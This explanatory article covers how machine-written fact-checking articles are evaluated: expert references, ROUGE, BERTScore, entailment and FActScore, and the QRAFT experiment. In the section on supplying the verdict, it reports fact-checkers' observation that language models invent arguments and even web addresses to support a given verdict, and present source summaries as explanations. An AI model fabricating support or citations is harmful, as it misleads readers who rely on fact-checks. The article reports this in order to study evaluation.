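# Evaluating machine-written fact-checking articles: expert references, automatic metrics and expert judgement

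## What a fact-checking article does and what an expert reference offers

Fact-checking organisations investigate public claims and publish what they find. Well-known ones include PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States, Full Fact in Britain and Alt News in India. A fact-checker picks a claim from a speech, a news report or a social media post, looks for relevant sources, decides how true the claim is, and writes an article for the general public. The decision is usually a verdict such as "false", "half true" or "missing context". In the article, the fact-checker presents the claim, discusses the evidence and argues that the evidence justifies the verdict.

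Computer scientists have worked on automating this process for more than a decade. Most of their systems produce a verdict, and some add a few sentences of explanation. Large language models can now draft the whole article, so researchers need a way to tell good drafts from bad ones. They usually have the model write about a claim that a professional has already checked, then compare its text with the professional's article, which serves as the reference. The usefulness of this comparison depends on what the professional set out to do in the article and how much of that a score captures.

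### Verdict, justification and article

A record in CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3*, the official page of a 2026 competition in generating fact-checking articles, shows the difference between the three forms. The claim is "OpIndia claimed Greta Thunberg's real name is Ghazala bhat". OpIndia is an Indian news site, Thunberg is the Swedish climate activist, and Alt News rated the claim false in February 2021. A reader who has only the word "false" cannot tell whether Thunberg has a different name or OpIndia never wrote the story. The web address of the Alt News article settles this, because it contains the words "morphed opindia screengrab", meaning that somebody had doctored a screenshot of the site.

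One or two sentences saying this would be a justification, a short text that gives the reasons for a verdict. A full article also needs to show readers how the fact-checker established that the screenshot was forged, and readers may want to know who spread it and why people believed it.

The forms differ greatly in length. In the PolitiFact texts that Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, the full reasoning averaged 904 words and the summary justification 89. The reference articles in the 2026 competition averaged 2,105 words, according to Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*. But a justification of that length would still not be an article. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, point out that fact-checkers also use the article to supply background,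 trace where the claim came from, clarify its likely interpretations and answer counter-arguments. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, make a similar distinction, saying that both kinds of text must be faithful to the evidence but only the article has to work as a structured narrative.

### What fact-checkers ask of an article

Sahnan and colleagues interviewed four experts from leading fact-checking organisations individually for about an hour each. They began with open questions about what the expert expects from an article. Then they showed the expert a sample claim with its verdict and evidence, followed by an article that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written from such data.

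Above all, the experts wanted the article to clarify the claim accurately, with arguments that show how the evidence supports or refutes it and so leads to the verdict. They also wanted it to describe the setting in which somebody made the claim and what that person meant or implied. One expert insisted on publicly available sources for every argument, so that readers can check that the writer has not misrepresented anything. The experts were less strict about structure. An article usually opens with the claim, then gives the arguments and ends with a conclusion, but this varies between organisations. Some organisations also require the fact-checker to explain why the claim was worth checking, for instance because it was spreading widely or could do harm.

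The same experts had doubts about machine-written articles, including one that directly concerns evaluation. In one fact-checker's experience, AI systems treat a summary of the sources as an explanation of the verdict. The two can look alike, since both mention the evidence and may include links and end with the correct rating. But in a summary, the writer reports what each source contains and leaves the reader to work out what it means for the claim.

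An earlier interview study, *Show Me the Work*, covers related questions in more depth. In June and July 2024, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) asked ten fact-checking professionals from five continents how they explain their decisions to the public and what explanations they want from automated tools. The most prominent theme was replication. Fact-checkers want readers to be able to retrace an investigation by opening the same database, going to the same page and comparing the same figures. Some avoid paid software because readers could not repeat the check with it. Similarly, they expect an automated tool to show which sources it examined and which passage in them led to its output.

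The explanation should also convey uncertainty, but a percentage alone is of little use to fact-checkers. One interviewee said a tool reporting 70 per cent confidence would make him more sceptical. He would welcome the figure if it came with a reason, such as that the key data come from a scientist with several retracted papers. When the evidence has gaps, fact-checkers want to know what is missing so that they can look for it.

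Warren and colleagues also found that the explanation depends on the verdict. For a false claim, the writer shows how anyone can know it is false, and often where the false information came from. A misleading claim may contain nothing untrue, so the writer has to show what it leaves out and why the omission matters. Half-true claims need longer, more careful treatment for the same reason. Some fact-checkers give up on an unverifiable claim, while others publish the available evidence and let readers judge. The interviewees knew that one-word verdicts blur these differences. Readers grasp "false" at once and may remember nothing else. Full Fact and the Italian organisation Pagella Politica therefore publish verdicts of a sentence or more.

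A Polish fact-checker in that study compared the bullet-point summary at the head of an article to a proof in philosophy. The arguments must "completely justify the last point", which is the verdict. If they do not, the team stops and works on the article further. This is the closest thing in the two sets of interviews to a practical test of whether a verdict is justified, and colleagues apply it by reading.

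Fourteen people is a small sample, and they described their aims, which their published articles may not always achieve. Still, the two studies agree on the main points, and Warren and colleagues heard no new themes after their eighth interview.

### The task, with the verdict supplied

Sahnan and colleagues defined article writing as a formal task. A system receives a set X = {C, V, E}, where C is a claim, V its verdict and E the evidence (the source documents the fact-checker consulted), and must generate an article D. For evaluation, the researchers also have a reference article R, which an expert wrote about the same claim. They built their own drafting system, QRAFT, for the task. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, keep the same input and output for the competition and treat the expert's article as the ground truth.

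The system receives both the evidence and the verdict on the claim, so an evaluation can only measure how well it justifies a conclusion that somebody else has reached. A model with an excellent score on this task may be unable to recognise a false claim. Stating the correct verdict in its article does not show that it can judge claims, because the verdict was part of its input.

Real fact-checkers work from evidence to verdict, whereas a system that is given the verdict first can easily invent support for it. One expert told Sahnan and colleagues that language models do this, making up arguments and even web addresses. Designers have handled the problem differently. In Truong and Tian's "verdict anchoring", the model writes towards the known rating, which they expected to bring its article closer to the reference. Hasan and colleagues treat the rating as a strong prior and instruct the model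 to report any conflict between the evidence and the verdict instead of explaining it away. Their instruction is more honest, but it may lower the article's score when the reference contains no such conflict, because an evaluator who compares the two texts will see only a disagreement.

### Where the claims and references come from

Three datasets supply the material for most of this work.

| Dataset | Claims | Period | Verdict labels |
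|---|---|---|---|
| WatClaimCheck | 33,721 | December 1996 to July 2021 | 86, also mapped to 3 |
| ExClaim, test claims in use | 987 | November 2008 to March 2021 | 18 |
| AmbiguousSnopes | 240 | October 2022 to August 2024 | 7 |

*WatClaimCheck* (Khan, Wang and Poupart, 2022) collects claims from eight fact-checking services, along with the fact-checkers' articles and the sources those articles link to. (Its introduction gives the total as 33,697 claims, but its data splits add up to 33,721.) Including the linked sources was the main advance, because several earlier datasets gathered evidence through a web search after the fact-check had appeared, and such searches tend to return news stories that repeat the fact-checker's verdict. Khan and colleagues also reduced the services' 86 different labels to three (true, partly true or false, and false). The 2026 competition uses this dataset for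 training and validation.

Zeng and Gao built ExClaim from WatClaimCheck in 2024 as a benchmark for short justifications, using the concluding paragraphs of fact-checkers' articles as references. Sahnan and colleagues instead used the same articles in full, and kept only the 987 test claims for which they had the full text of the sources. The most common label among these claims is "false", with 380, and another 137 are "half true". Some labels, such as "mixed" and "faux", occur only once because each fact-checking organisation uses its own vocabulary.

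Sahnan and colleagues built AmbiguousSnopes after the experts told them that a useful system must also cope with claims that professionals find hard. It contains 240 claims from Snopes that could not be judged simply true or simply false, 118 of which are labelled "mixture". Struß and colleagues put the total at 220 in their plan for the competition.

Each claim in these collections has one reference article. A professional wrote it about that specific claim and recorded the sources, and colleagues had often reviewed it. One of the fact-checkers in the study by Warren and colleagues works in a team where everyone has to agree before an article appears. But the same evidence would have allowed many other articles. Another competent writer might start from a different source, choose another order or spend more time on the claim's history. Sahnan and colleagues warn that measures of textual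 similarity can then give an acceptable draft a lower score because its style differs. The reference also does not record how the expert reached the verdict. Research is often chaotic, as one interviewee told Warren and colleagues, and the writer puts it in order afterwards.

The evidence set is also less complete than its definition suggests. Khan and colleagues removed sources that were behind paywalls or were not text. Truong and Tian examined 200 claims and found between 2 and 94 sources per claim, with a median of 6. Some files held documents of up to 148,000 words, while others held only navigation menus, cookie banners or a paywall notice. In the Thunberg record, the evidence consists of three Twitter posts and a Facebook photo search, although the case depends on a picture. Alt News could look at the screenshot, but a system that receives only the text from those pages probably cannot.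 If the Alt News article describes the picture in detail, the system could not match that part without inventing details.

Memorization can distort the comparison in the other direction. The expert articles are public web pages, and developers may well have trained their models on them. A draft could then closely resemble the reference partly because the model memorized it.

### Four questions an evaluator can ask

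Suppose a politician says that unemployment doubled under the governor, and a fact-checker rates the claim half true. A model receives the claim, the rating and three pages from a statistical office. It writes that the rate was 4 per cent when the governor took office and 8 per cent two years later, that neighbouring states saw the same rise, and that a pandemic began during those two years. Each sentence links to the page that confirms it. The draft ends with the words "the claim is half true".

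The text resembles the reference if the expert used the same three figures in the same order. The evaluator can measure this resemblance by counting shared words or by using a language model to compare meanings.

To check automatically whether each statement is supported, researchers use entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. For example, "the rate rose from 4 to 8 per cent" entails "the rate rose", but not the reverse. A trained classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the classifier used in the competition, a language model called RoBERTa with further training on a collection of sentence pairs. The meaning of the result depends on which text the draft is tested against. Testing the draft's sentences against the source documents shows whether the evidence supports them,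 while testing them against the expert's article shows only whether the draft agrees with the expert, which is a resemblance in content instead of wording.

*Are the citations right?* In the example they are. A citation can be right or wrong regardless of whether the statement it supports is true. The model could link a correct 8 per cent figure to the page about neighbouring states, or repeat an error from a page and cite that page correctly.

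*Does the argument establish the verdict?* No, because the draft contains three facts and a rating but nothing that connects them. It needs a sentence explaining that the figures are correct, but that unemployment rose just as much in states with other governors, so the blame implied in the claim does not follow. The reader could then see which half of the claim is true. As it stands, the draft is the kind of summary that worried the expert in the interviews, though it may still pass checks of resemblance, support and citations.

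These questions are not fully independent. An argument from an invented figure establishes nothing, however well constructed, so justification requires supported statements, though support alone is not enough. Justification does not require resemblance to the reference. A draft that used regional wage data and reached the same verdict through different reasoning could be sound and look nothing like the reference.

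Khan and colleagues remark that anyone who reads a fact-checker's article should be able to arrive at the same verdict, which suggests a practical test for the argument. An evaluator could delete the verdict from a draft, so that readers can't just copy it, and ask them to infer it. Passing this test would not show that the argument is fair, because a writer can also steer readers to the intended rating by leaving out all the inconvenient evidence.

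### Ratings, correlation and agreement

A more direct way is to ask fact-checkers to judge the article, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 with a written description for each point. The questionnaire of Sahnan and colleagues includes an item on how the article discusses the evidence. A score of 2 means that it mostly just summarises the sources, 4 that it constructs arguments with some gaps in their logic, and 5 that it constructs accurate arguments from the contents of each source. This item comes closest to measuring whether the article justifies its verdict, although the top score requires an argument from every source, and a good writer might not need them all. A separate item on publishability rates how usable the expert finds the draft, from "of no use", through a first draft that would save time (a score of 3), to an article ready to publish.

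Such ratings are ordered categories. The step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, but researchers who report an average treat the steps as equal.

Once experts have rated a set of articles, researchers can test an automatic score against their ratings. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. It does not show whether one set is consistently higher than the other. If a model judge, a language model that grades texts against written criteria, rated every article exactly one point above the expert, the correlation would still be 1.

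Rater agreement measures how often two raters give the same article the same score. Researchers often correct it for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases in which the raters agree and c is the share expected by chance. If two fact-checkers agree on 60 per cent of articles and chance would produce 50 per cent, κ is only 0.2. Agreement that low between experts makes their ratings a poor standard for judging a machine's scores, since scores that matched one expert's would often differ from the other's.

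## Scoring short justifications by word overlap, 2020 to 2024

Before language models could draft a whole fact-checking article, researchers had them produce a justification of a few sentences and measured how many of its words also appeared in the expert's version. This work is now outdated, since the systems of 2020 copied sentences instead of writing them, and the 2026 competition, as Truong and Tian describe it, scores articles on entailment, citations and evidence coverage instead of shared words. But it includes an early comparison between an automatic score for such texts and human readers' opinions, and the two did not match.

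According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), showing which evidence a system relied on is only a basic form of justification. A justification must also explain how the evidence bears on the claim, state any assumptions and set out the reasoning that leads to the verdict. Word overlap with a reference text measures none of this directly, so its usefulness depends on whether well-reasoned justifications also tend to share the reference's wording.

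### Counting shared words with ROUGE

The usual score was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. Let m be the number of words (or pairs) that the two texts share, g the number in the generated text and r the number in the reference. A word that occurs twice in both texts counts as two matches. Then:

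precision P = m / g

recall R = m / r

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (g + r)

Precision falls when the generated text contains words the reference lacks, and recall falls when it omits words the reference contains. F1 combines the two. ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but m is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

In an invented example, somebody claims that the recent rise in carbon dioxide is natural, and an expert writes this 16-word reference: "The claim is false because isotope data show the added carbon dioxide comes from fossil fuels." Text A repeats the reference but changes "false" to "true". Text B reads: "Carbon released by burning coal and oil carries a distinct signature, and that signature matches the rise, so nature is not the cause." Text C contains only the first four words of the reference, "The claim is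 false", and gives no reason.

| Text | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong verdict, expert's wording | 30/32 = 0.94 | 26/30 = 0.87 | 30/32 = 0.94 |
| B: right argument, own wording | 8/39 = 0.21 | 0/37 = 0 | 6/39 = 0.15 |
| C: bare verdict | 8/20 = 0.40 | 6/18 = 0.33 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

Text A shares 15 of its 16 words with the reference and contradicts it. Text B shares only four of its 23 words, "carbon", "is" and "the" twice, and of these only "carbon" relates to the subject. Text B has no pair of neighbouring words in common with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 score is zero, the same as for an unrelated text. The bare verdict gets almost twice the ROUGE-1 score of Text B, the only text that gives reasons for it.

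The three invented sentences exaggerate the problem. Such extremes are rarer in longer texts, because writers on the same subject share names, figures and technical terms.

### Matching meanings with BERTScore

Exact matching can give a good paraphrase a low score. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, gave the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". The sentence "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score by the formula above is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" means something else but scores 0.44 because it shares two words.

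BERTScore, their alternative, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and on the sentence around it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when both point the same way. The program then finds, for each reference word x, the most similar generated word y, and averages the results:

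R = (1/r) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision matches each generated word to the most similar reference word and averages the similarities: P = (1/g) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ). F1 combines precision and recall as before. Users can also give rare words more weight, so that "isotope" counts for more than "the".

Raw scores tend to be high, so Zhang and colleagues estimated a baseline b, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences, and rescaled each result as (R − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25. Rescaling doesn't change how systems rank, but reading a raw 0.85 as "85 per cent right" is badly misleading.

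In tests on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, the metric generally followed human judgements more closely than older metrics did. Those tasks suit it, since two good translations of the same sentence should mean the same thing, whereas two good justifications may rest on different facts.

BERTScore should help text B, because "coal" and "oil" are close in meaning to "fossil fuels". It helps much less with text A. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so their vectors lie close together, as *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) explains. In its example, a translation with "anger" in place of "happiness" scored 0.85, but this is weak evidence on its own because raw scores fall in a narrow range. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) offers a more informative comparison. For all three metrics,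 the average score after one critical error, such as a reversed sentiment, differed by at most three points from the average after one harmless error.

Metrics of this kind also have trouble with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes tests in which they rated sentences as highly similar to their negations. This matters for fact-checks because the whole finding may be whether something did or did not happen.

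### Ranking extracts from PolitiFact articles

PolitiFact ends its articles with a short summary of the reasons for the rating. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues used these summaries as references and gave their systems the rest of the article, which the paper calls the ruling comments. They trained on 10,146 claims and tested on 1,255. They removed sentences containing the rating or similar words so that a system could not gain points the way text C does.

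Each system chose four sentences from the ruling comments, which set out the fact-checker's reasoning, to match the same fact-checker's summary as closely as possible. More than 70 per cent of the words in the summaries already occurred in the comments.

The researchers also used ROUGE to set the training target. For each article, they picked the four sentences that together best matched the summary by ROUGE-2, and trained one model, Explain-Extractive, to select them. They trained a second model, Explain-MT, to select the sentences and predict the claim's rating at the same time. For comparison, they also scored the first four sentences of each article and the four best-matching sentences, whose score is roughly the highest any extract could reach.

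The table shows ROUGE scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and the average rank human annotators gave each explanation, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Rank for coverage | Rank overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's summary | reference | reference | reference | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Explain-Extractive | 35.70 | 13.51 | 31.58 | 1.89 | 2.03 |
| Explain-MT | 35.13 | 12.90 | 30.93 | 1.68 | 1.90 |
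| First four sentences | 28.11 | 6.96 | 24.38 | not ranked | not ranked |
| Best-matching sentences | 43.57 | 22.23 | 39.26 | not ranked | not ranked |

Three annotators ranked the explanations for 40 randomly chosen test claims. The paper does not describe them as professional fact-checkers. They worked separately, saw the three texts in shuffled order without knowing their origin, and could award ties. Explain-Extractive had the best score on every ROUGE measure, but all three annotators preferred Explain-MT for coverage, meaning that it left out fewer important points, and two of the three preferred it for overall quality.

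On the other two criteria, the human judges ranked the two models in the same order as ROUGE. Explain-Extractive did slightly better at avoiding redundancy (1.75 against 1.79) and contradictions (1.40 against 1.48). But the result for contradictions means very little, because Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects agreement for chance, was −0.1. Alpha was only 0.26 for coverage and 0.32 for overall quality, while researchers often look for at least 0.67.

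The reversal also involved two models only about half a point apart on a scale of 100, and nobody ranked the much weaker selection of the first four sentences. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that ROUGE cannot be used to rank two similar systems by quality, but it does not show whether ROUGE can be used to distinguish a decent system from a bad one.

A second exercise came closer to testing justification. Two annotators read each explanation and used it to decide whether the claim was true or false. Both answered correctly for 40.3 per cent of PolitiFact's summaries, 30.0 per cent of the Explain-MT texts and 23.7 per cent of the Explain-Extractive texts, which again reverses the ROUGE order. Both found the information insufficient for a quarter of the Explain-Extractive texts, compared with 18.8 per cent of the Explain-MT texts and 6.5 per cent of the summaries.

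Even 40 per cent is not impressive, since two people guessing at random would both be right 25 per cent of the time. Having only two answers to choose from may explain part of the difficulty, because a half-true claim fits neither. When annotators had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, the share of PolitiFact's own summaries on which both were right fell to 20.8 per cent.

One of the paper's examples shows how a lower-scoring text can explain more. During a campaign for the US Senate, Marco Rubio said that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, and PolitiFact rated this half true. The reference consists of a question about how Rubio fared on his numbers and a sentence repeating what he said. Explain-Extractive selected sentences that also repeat the statement. Explain-MT included a count of 699,924 cancelled trials, slightly more than half of the 1.3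 million. It scored lower on ROUGE because the reference contained neither that figure nor any reason for the rating. Automatic extraction of the summary may have cut the reason off.

Another reference includes the line "To comment on this ruling, go to NJ.com." A system that copied it would have raised its score.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the six ratings from different texts. The F1, averaged over the ratings, was 0.443 with PolitiFact's summaries as input, 0.313 with the full ruling comments, and 0.300 with the sentences closest in wording to the summaries. Those sentences evidently lacked much of the information about the verdict that the summaries contained.

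### Writing from the evidence instead

Truong and Tian point out that it is unrealistic to generate justifications by shortening a finished fact-check, because the article does not exist until a fact-checker has verified the claim. Zeng and Gao's JustiLM (2024) instead retrieves evidence documents and generates a justification from them, using fact-checkers' articles only as an additional signal during training. The reference justifications come from their ExClaim dataset.

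This task is harder and more useful, and it changes what an overlap score means. In the PolitiFact experiment, a system could match the expert's wording by copying it. Here, the evidence for a claim about unemployment might be a statistical table, a speech and a news report, none of which contains the fact-checker's sentence about why the comparison is misleading. The system has to explain in its own words how the evidence leads to the verdict, and overlap metrics are worst at recognising good alternative wording in this part of the text.

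ROUGE scores are therefore not comparable across the two tasks. A system that writes from evidence may score lower because it reasons worse, or only because its wording is further from the expert's. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between systems that write from evidence. One that tends to write in the style of a fact-checker's conclusion has an advantage over one that explains the sources more plainly, regardless of the quality of their arguments.

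### One reference among many possible ones

The carbon dioxide example used one reference. Suppose a second expert had written: "Carbon from burning coal and oil has a distinct signature, so nature is not the cause of the rise." Text B now shares 16 words with the 19-word reference and scores 32/42 = 0.76. Text A shares five and scores 10/35 = 0.29. Neither text has changed, and the order has reversed. (The second reference is deliberately close to text B, just as the first was close to text A.)

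*References Matter* (2025) measured this effect in three collections where several people had summarised each document, scoring each human summary against the others. If the metric measured quality well, these scores should have been high, but the average ROUGE-L scores were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. Compared with these averages, Explain-Extractive's 31.58 in the PolitiFact experiment does not look poor, although the comparison is loose because the texts differ in kind and length.

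The choice of reference also affected how the systems ranked. The researchers drew references at random, ranked the summarisation systems, repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, rankings by ROUGE with a single reference agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. BERTScore rankings were more stable there, and one version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one.

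That advantage did not hold on every dataset. BERTScore's rankings were also unstable on GUMSum, which covers 12 genres. On a collection of extremely short summaries, every metric was fairly stable, which makes sense because a 75-character limit leaves writers little room to differ.

Fact-checkers have far more choice in how to argue. One might refute the claim about carbon dioxide with isotope data, another with fuel sales and a third by showing that the oceans are absorbing carbon instead of releasing it. All three could be right, but a metric that used one as its only reference would give the other two low scores. Adding references would help with differences in wording and order, but a professional would have to write each one, and no set would contain every sound argument.

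### What overlap scores can still do

According to *References Matter*, these metrics are simple and reproducible, need little computing power and adapt easily to other languages. A researcher can score thousands of texts in minutes and get the same scores a year later, which a panel of fact-checkers cannot do. In the paper's survey of recent summarisation research, 79 per cent of papers used ROUGE and 44 per cent used BERTScore.

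Overlap scores can also expose very poor output. In the PolitiFact experiment, the first four sentences of an article got about half the ROUGE-2 score of the trained models. This is plausible because these sentences often introduce the claim before any evidence appears. A system that returned empty pages, wrote about the wrong claim or repeated one phrase would also score poorly. This makes the scores a useful, free check for a developer who has just changed some code.

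Word overlap can track human judgement well in narrow tasks. *EXCGEC* (2024) tested explanations of grammatical errors in Chinese and found that ROUGE-1 correlated best with the scores of two annotators. Such explanations usually have one error to name and few ways to name it. The annotators could also see a model-written reference explanation while scoring, which probably led them to judge explanations partly by their resemblance to it.

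Word overlap becomes less useful as systems improve. *References Matter* found weak or no correlation between the metrics and human ratings of individual summaries, and the correlations were generally lower for modern language models than for older systems. Its raters, three master's students, typically scored the models' summaries above the human ones. If a generated text may be better than its reference, differing from the reference could just as well be a sign of quality. This was a smaller concern in 2020, when systems picked four sentences, sometimes badly.

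*Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers* (2024) trained models to predict people's ratings of explanations directly. On the more objective questions, the best predictions correlated with the human answers at about 0.7. When predicting how convincing an explanation was, or how good it was overall, the models only slightly outperformed simple statistical baselines.

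## The QRAFT experiment: full articles under automatic metrics

A 2,000-word article can differ from its reference in many more acceptable ways than a short justification can. Sahnan and colleagues faced this problem when they tested QRAFT, the drafting system they built after interviewing fact-checkers. They released the work in March 2025 and published it in 2026 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. No single measure seemed adequate, so they applied several to the same drafts, and which system scored best depended on the measure.

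### How QRAFT drafts an article

QRAFT consists of language models with separate instructions, called agents, that pass their work to one another. A planner collects short pieces of information relevant to the claim, called "nuggets", from the evidence and arranges them in an outline. A writer turns the outline into a first draft. Agents then simulate an editorial review by asking and answering questions about the draft, and compile a list of edits from the conversation.

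The agents run on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Both are OpenAI models from 2024 and now several generations old, so the scores below are weak evidence of how well a current model would write. The scores are still useful for comparing the measures.

Sahnan and colleagues compared QRAFT with GPT-4o-mini writing the article from a single prompt, with Storm, an earlier agent pipeline for long texts, and with some older methods. They used 1,227 claims from ExClaim and AmbiguousSnopes. Unlike the single-prompt baseline, QRAFT could use the larger model for part of its work, so any lead over that baseline combines the effects of the workflow and the stronger model.

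### Pasted evidence under BERTScore

The oddest result came from BERTScore, which matches words by meaning. One of the older methods, which only pasted sentences from the evidence, scored 0.83, higher than Storm at 0.82 and the one-prompt baseline at 0.79.

A string of pasted sentences is close to useless as a fact-checking article because it doesn't explain what the evidence means for the claim. It gets this score because the expert worked from the same sources and probably quoted them, so the two texts share many names, figures and technical terms. Only four points separate these three methods, and such a difference is a poor basis for choosing between drafts when a text without any argument can score higher.

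### Entailment, one sentence at a time

The entailment score should be harder to raise by copying vocabulary, because it depends on whether one text's statements follow from the other's. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) developed the underlying method in *SummaC* to detect news summaries that are inconsistent with their source. Entailment classifiers mostly learn from pairs of single sentences and do badly on long texts. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier given a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary all at once assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

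SummaC avoids this by splitting both texts into sentences and running the classifier on every pair. For the same example, it gives these probabilities that a document sentence entails a summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
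| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest values, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence the summary would score 0.985. For a source text A with sentences aᵢ and a tested text B with n sentences bⱼ, the formula is:

S(A→B) = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ P(aᵢ entails bⱼ)

This has the same form as recall in BERTScore, but uses entailment between sentences instead of similarity between words. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses all the values in a column, because a single outlier can otherwise determine the result.

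To compare a draft D with the expert's reference article R, the entailment score averages both directions:

E = ½ × [S(R→D) + S(D→R)]

S(R→D) is high when the expert's article supports what the draft states, and S(D→R) is high when the draft covers what the expert stated.

Suppose a reference has 100 sentences and a draft has 25, each of which perfectly restates a different sentence of the reference. S(R→D) is 1, S(D→R) is about 0.25 because the draft covers a quarter of the reference, and the entailment score is 0.63. If the writer then adds 25 true sentences from sources that the expert left out of the article, S(R→D) drops to 0.5 and S(D→R) stays the same. The entailment score falls by 0.25, to 0.38, even though the draft is now richer and perhaps better.

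Laban and colleagues knew that their method treats accurate background as an inconsistency, but they accepted this because the summarisation systems of the time were usually wrong when they added something. That choice makes less sense for a system that has six or more source documents to draw on and only one expert's selection to match.

The one-prompt baseline scored 0.34 on entailment and QRAFT scored 0.30. Both scores look low, but it is hard to say what a good score would be. Scoring a second expert's article on the same claim would help, but the datasets don't include any.

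SummaC has another weakness that matters particularly for fact-checks. In its standard form, it uses only the probability of entailment, so a draft sentence that contradicts the expert scores near zero, and so does a harmless sentence about something the expert never mentioned. Laban and colleagues also tried using the classifier's probability of contradiction, which gave small improvements with some classifiers and none with their best one. Entailment alone may be good enough for spotting faulty summaries, but whether a fact-check contradicts the expert or just adds to the expert's account can determine whether the article is wrong or good.

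The method also works poorly on sentences that combine information. A draft might explain that unemployment doubled in the state but also doubled in neighbouring states. If the expert's article gives these facts in separate sentences, neither sentence entails the combined statement, so the draft gets little credit for it. Laban and colleagues mention this problem for summaries that fuse sentences. Fact-checkers rely on such sentences because an argument has to bring pieces of evidence together.

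On six collections of news summaries, the trained version of SummaC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 per cent, five points above the best previous method, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The simpler version averaged 72.1 per cent, but its results ranged from 83.8 per cent on one collection to 58.4 per cent on another, whose summaries reworded their sources much more freely. Most of these summaries had three sentences or fewer. Fact-checking articles are far longer, and good ones make their argument in their own words, so 58.4 per cent may be the more relevant figure. Averaging over 1,227 claims cancels out the classifier's random errors, but it doesn't help if the classifier consistently scores one style of writing too low.

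### Counting atomic facts with FActScore

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed for biographies written by language models, uses units smaller than sentences because a single sentence often mixes true and false information. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

The procedure starts with a language model that splits the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. For every fact, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen knowledge source, and a language model decides whether they support it. The score is the share of supported facts:

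f(y) = (number of facts in text y that the knowledge source supports) / (number of facts in y)

One example in the paper is a sentence that says Ylona Garcia appeared in several television shows. It yields eight atomic facts, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Human annotators marked four facts as supported, two as unsupported, and two as irrelevant because they only elaborated on the unsupported ones. Irrelevant facts still count in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4/8 = 0.5.

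On this measure QRAFT scored 0.83 and the one-prompt baseline 0.74. Sahnan and colleagues write that QRAFT leads the next-best method by 11 points, but their table shows a lead of 9. They may have reported a relative difference, since 9 points is about 11 per cent of 0.83, but this is a guess.

Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the knowledge source, while Sahnan and colleagues used only the expert articles. The expert articles are a defensible choice, since professionals wrote and checked them, but using them alone means the score can count true statements as failures. If QRAFT takes a correct figure from one of the supplied sources and the expert didn't use that figure, the model checking the facts may find no support for it. The 17 per cent of QRAFT's facts that failed the check are therefore a mixture, in unknown proportions, of errors and true statements that the expert had no reason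 to include.

Wikipedia has the same problem on a smaller scale. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found that 3 were true. A single fact-checking article covers its subject far less fully than Wikipedia covers well-documented people, so the share of true but "unsupported" facts is probably higher here.

Later work suggests that the choice of reference can matter a lot. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims in generated biographies a second time, using only the subject's Wikipedia article. For methods that write long responses, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) dealt with this by reporting three scores for each model, one based on a single page, one that added search results and one that added linked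 pages. QRAFT's evaluators could similarly check each draft once against the expert's article and once against the evidence set.

The narrow knowledge source may put QRAFT at a disadvantage. QRAFT cites far more of the evidence than the baseline does, so it has more chances to include something the expert omitted. Its lead might well be larger if the evidence set also counted as a source.

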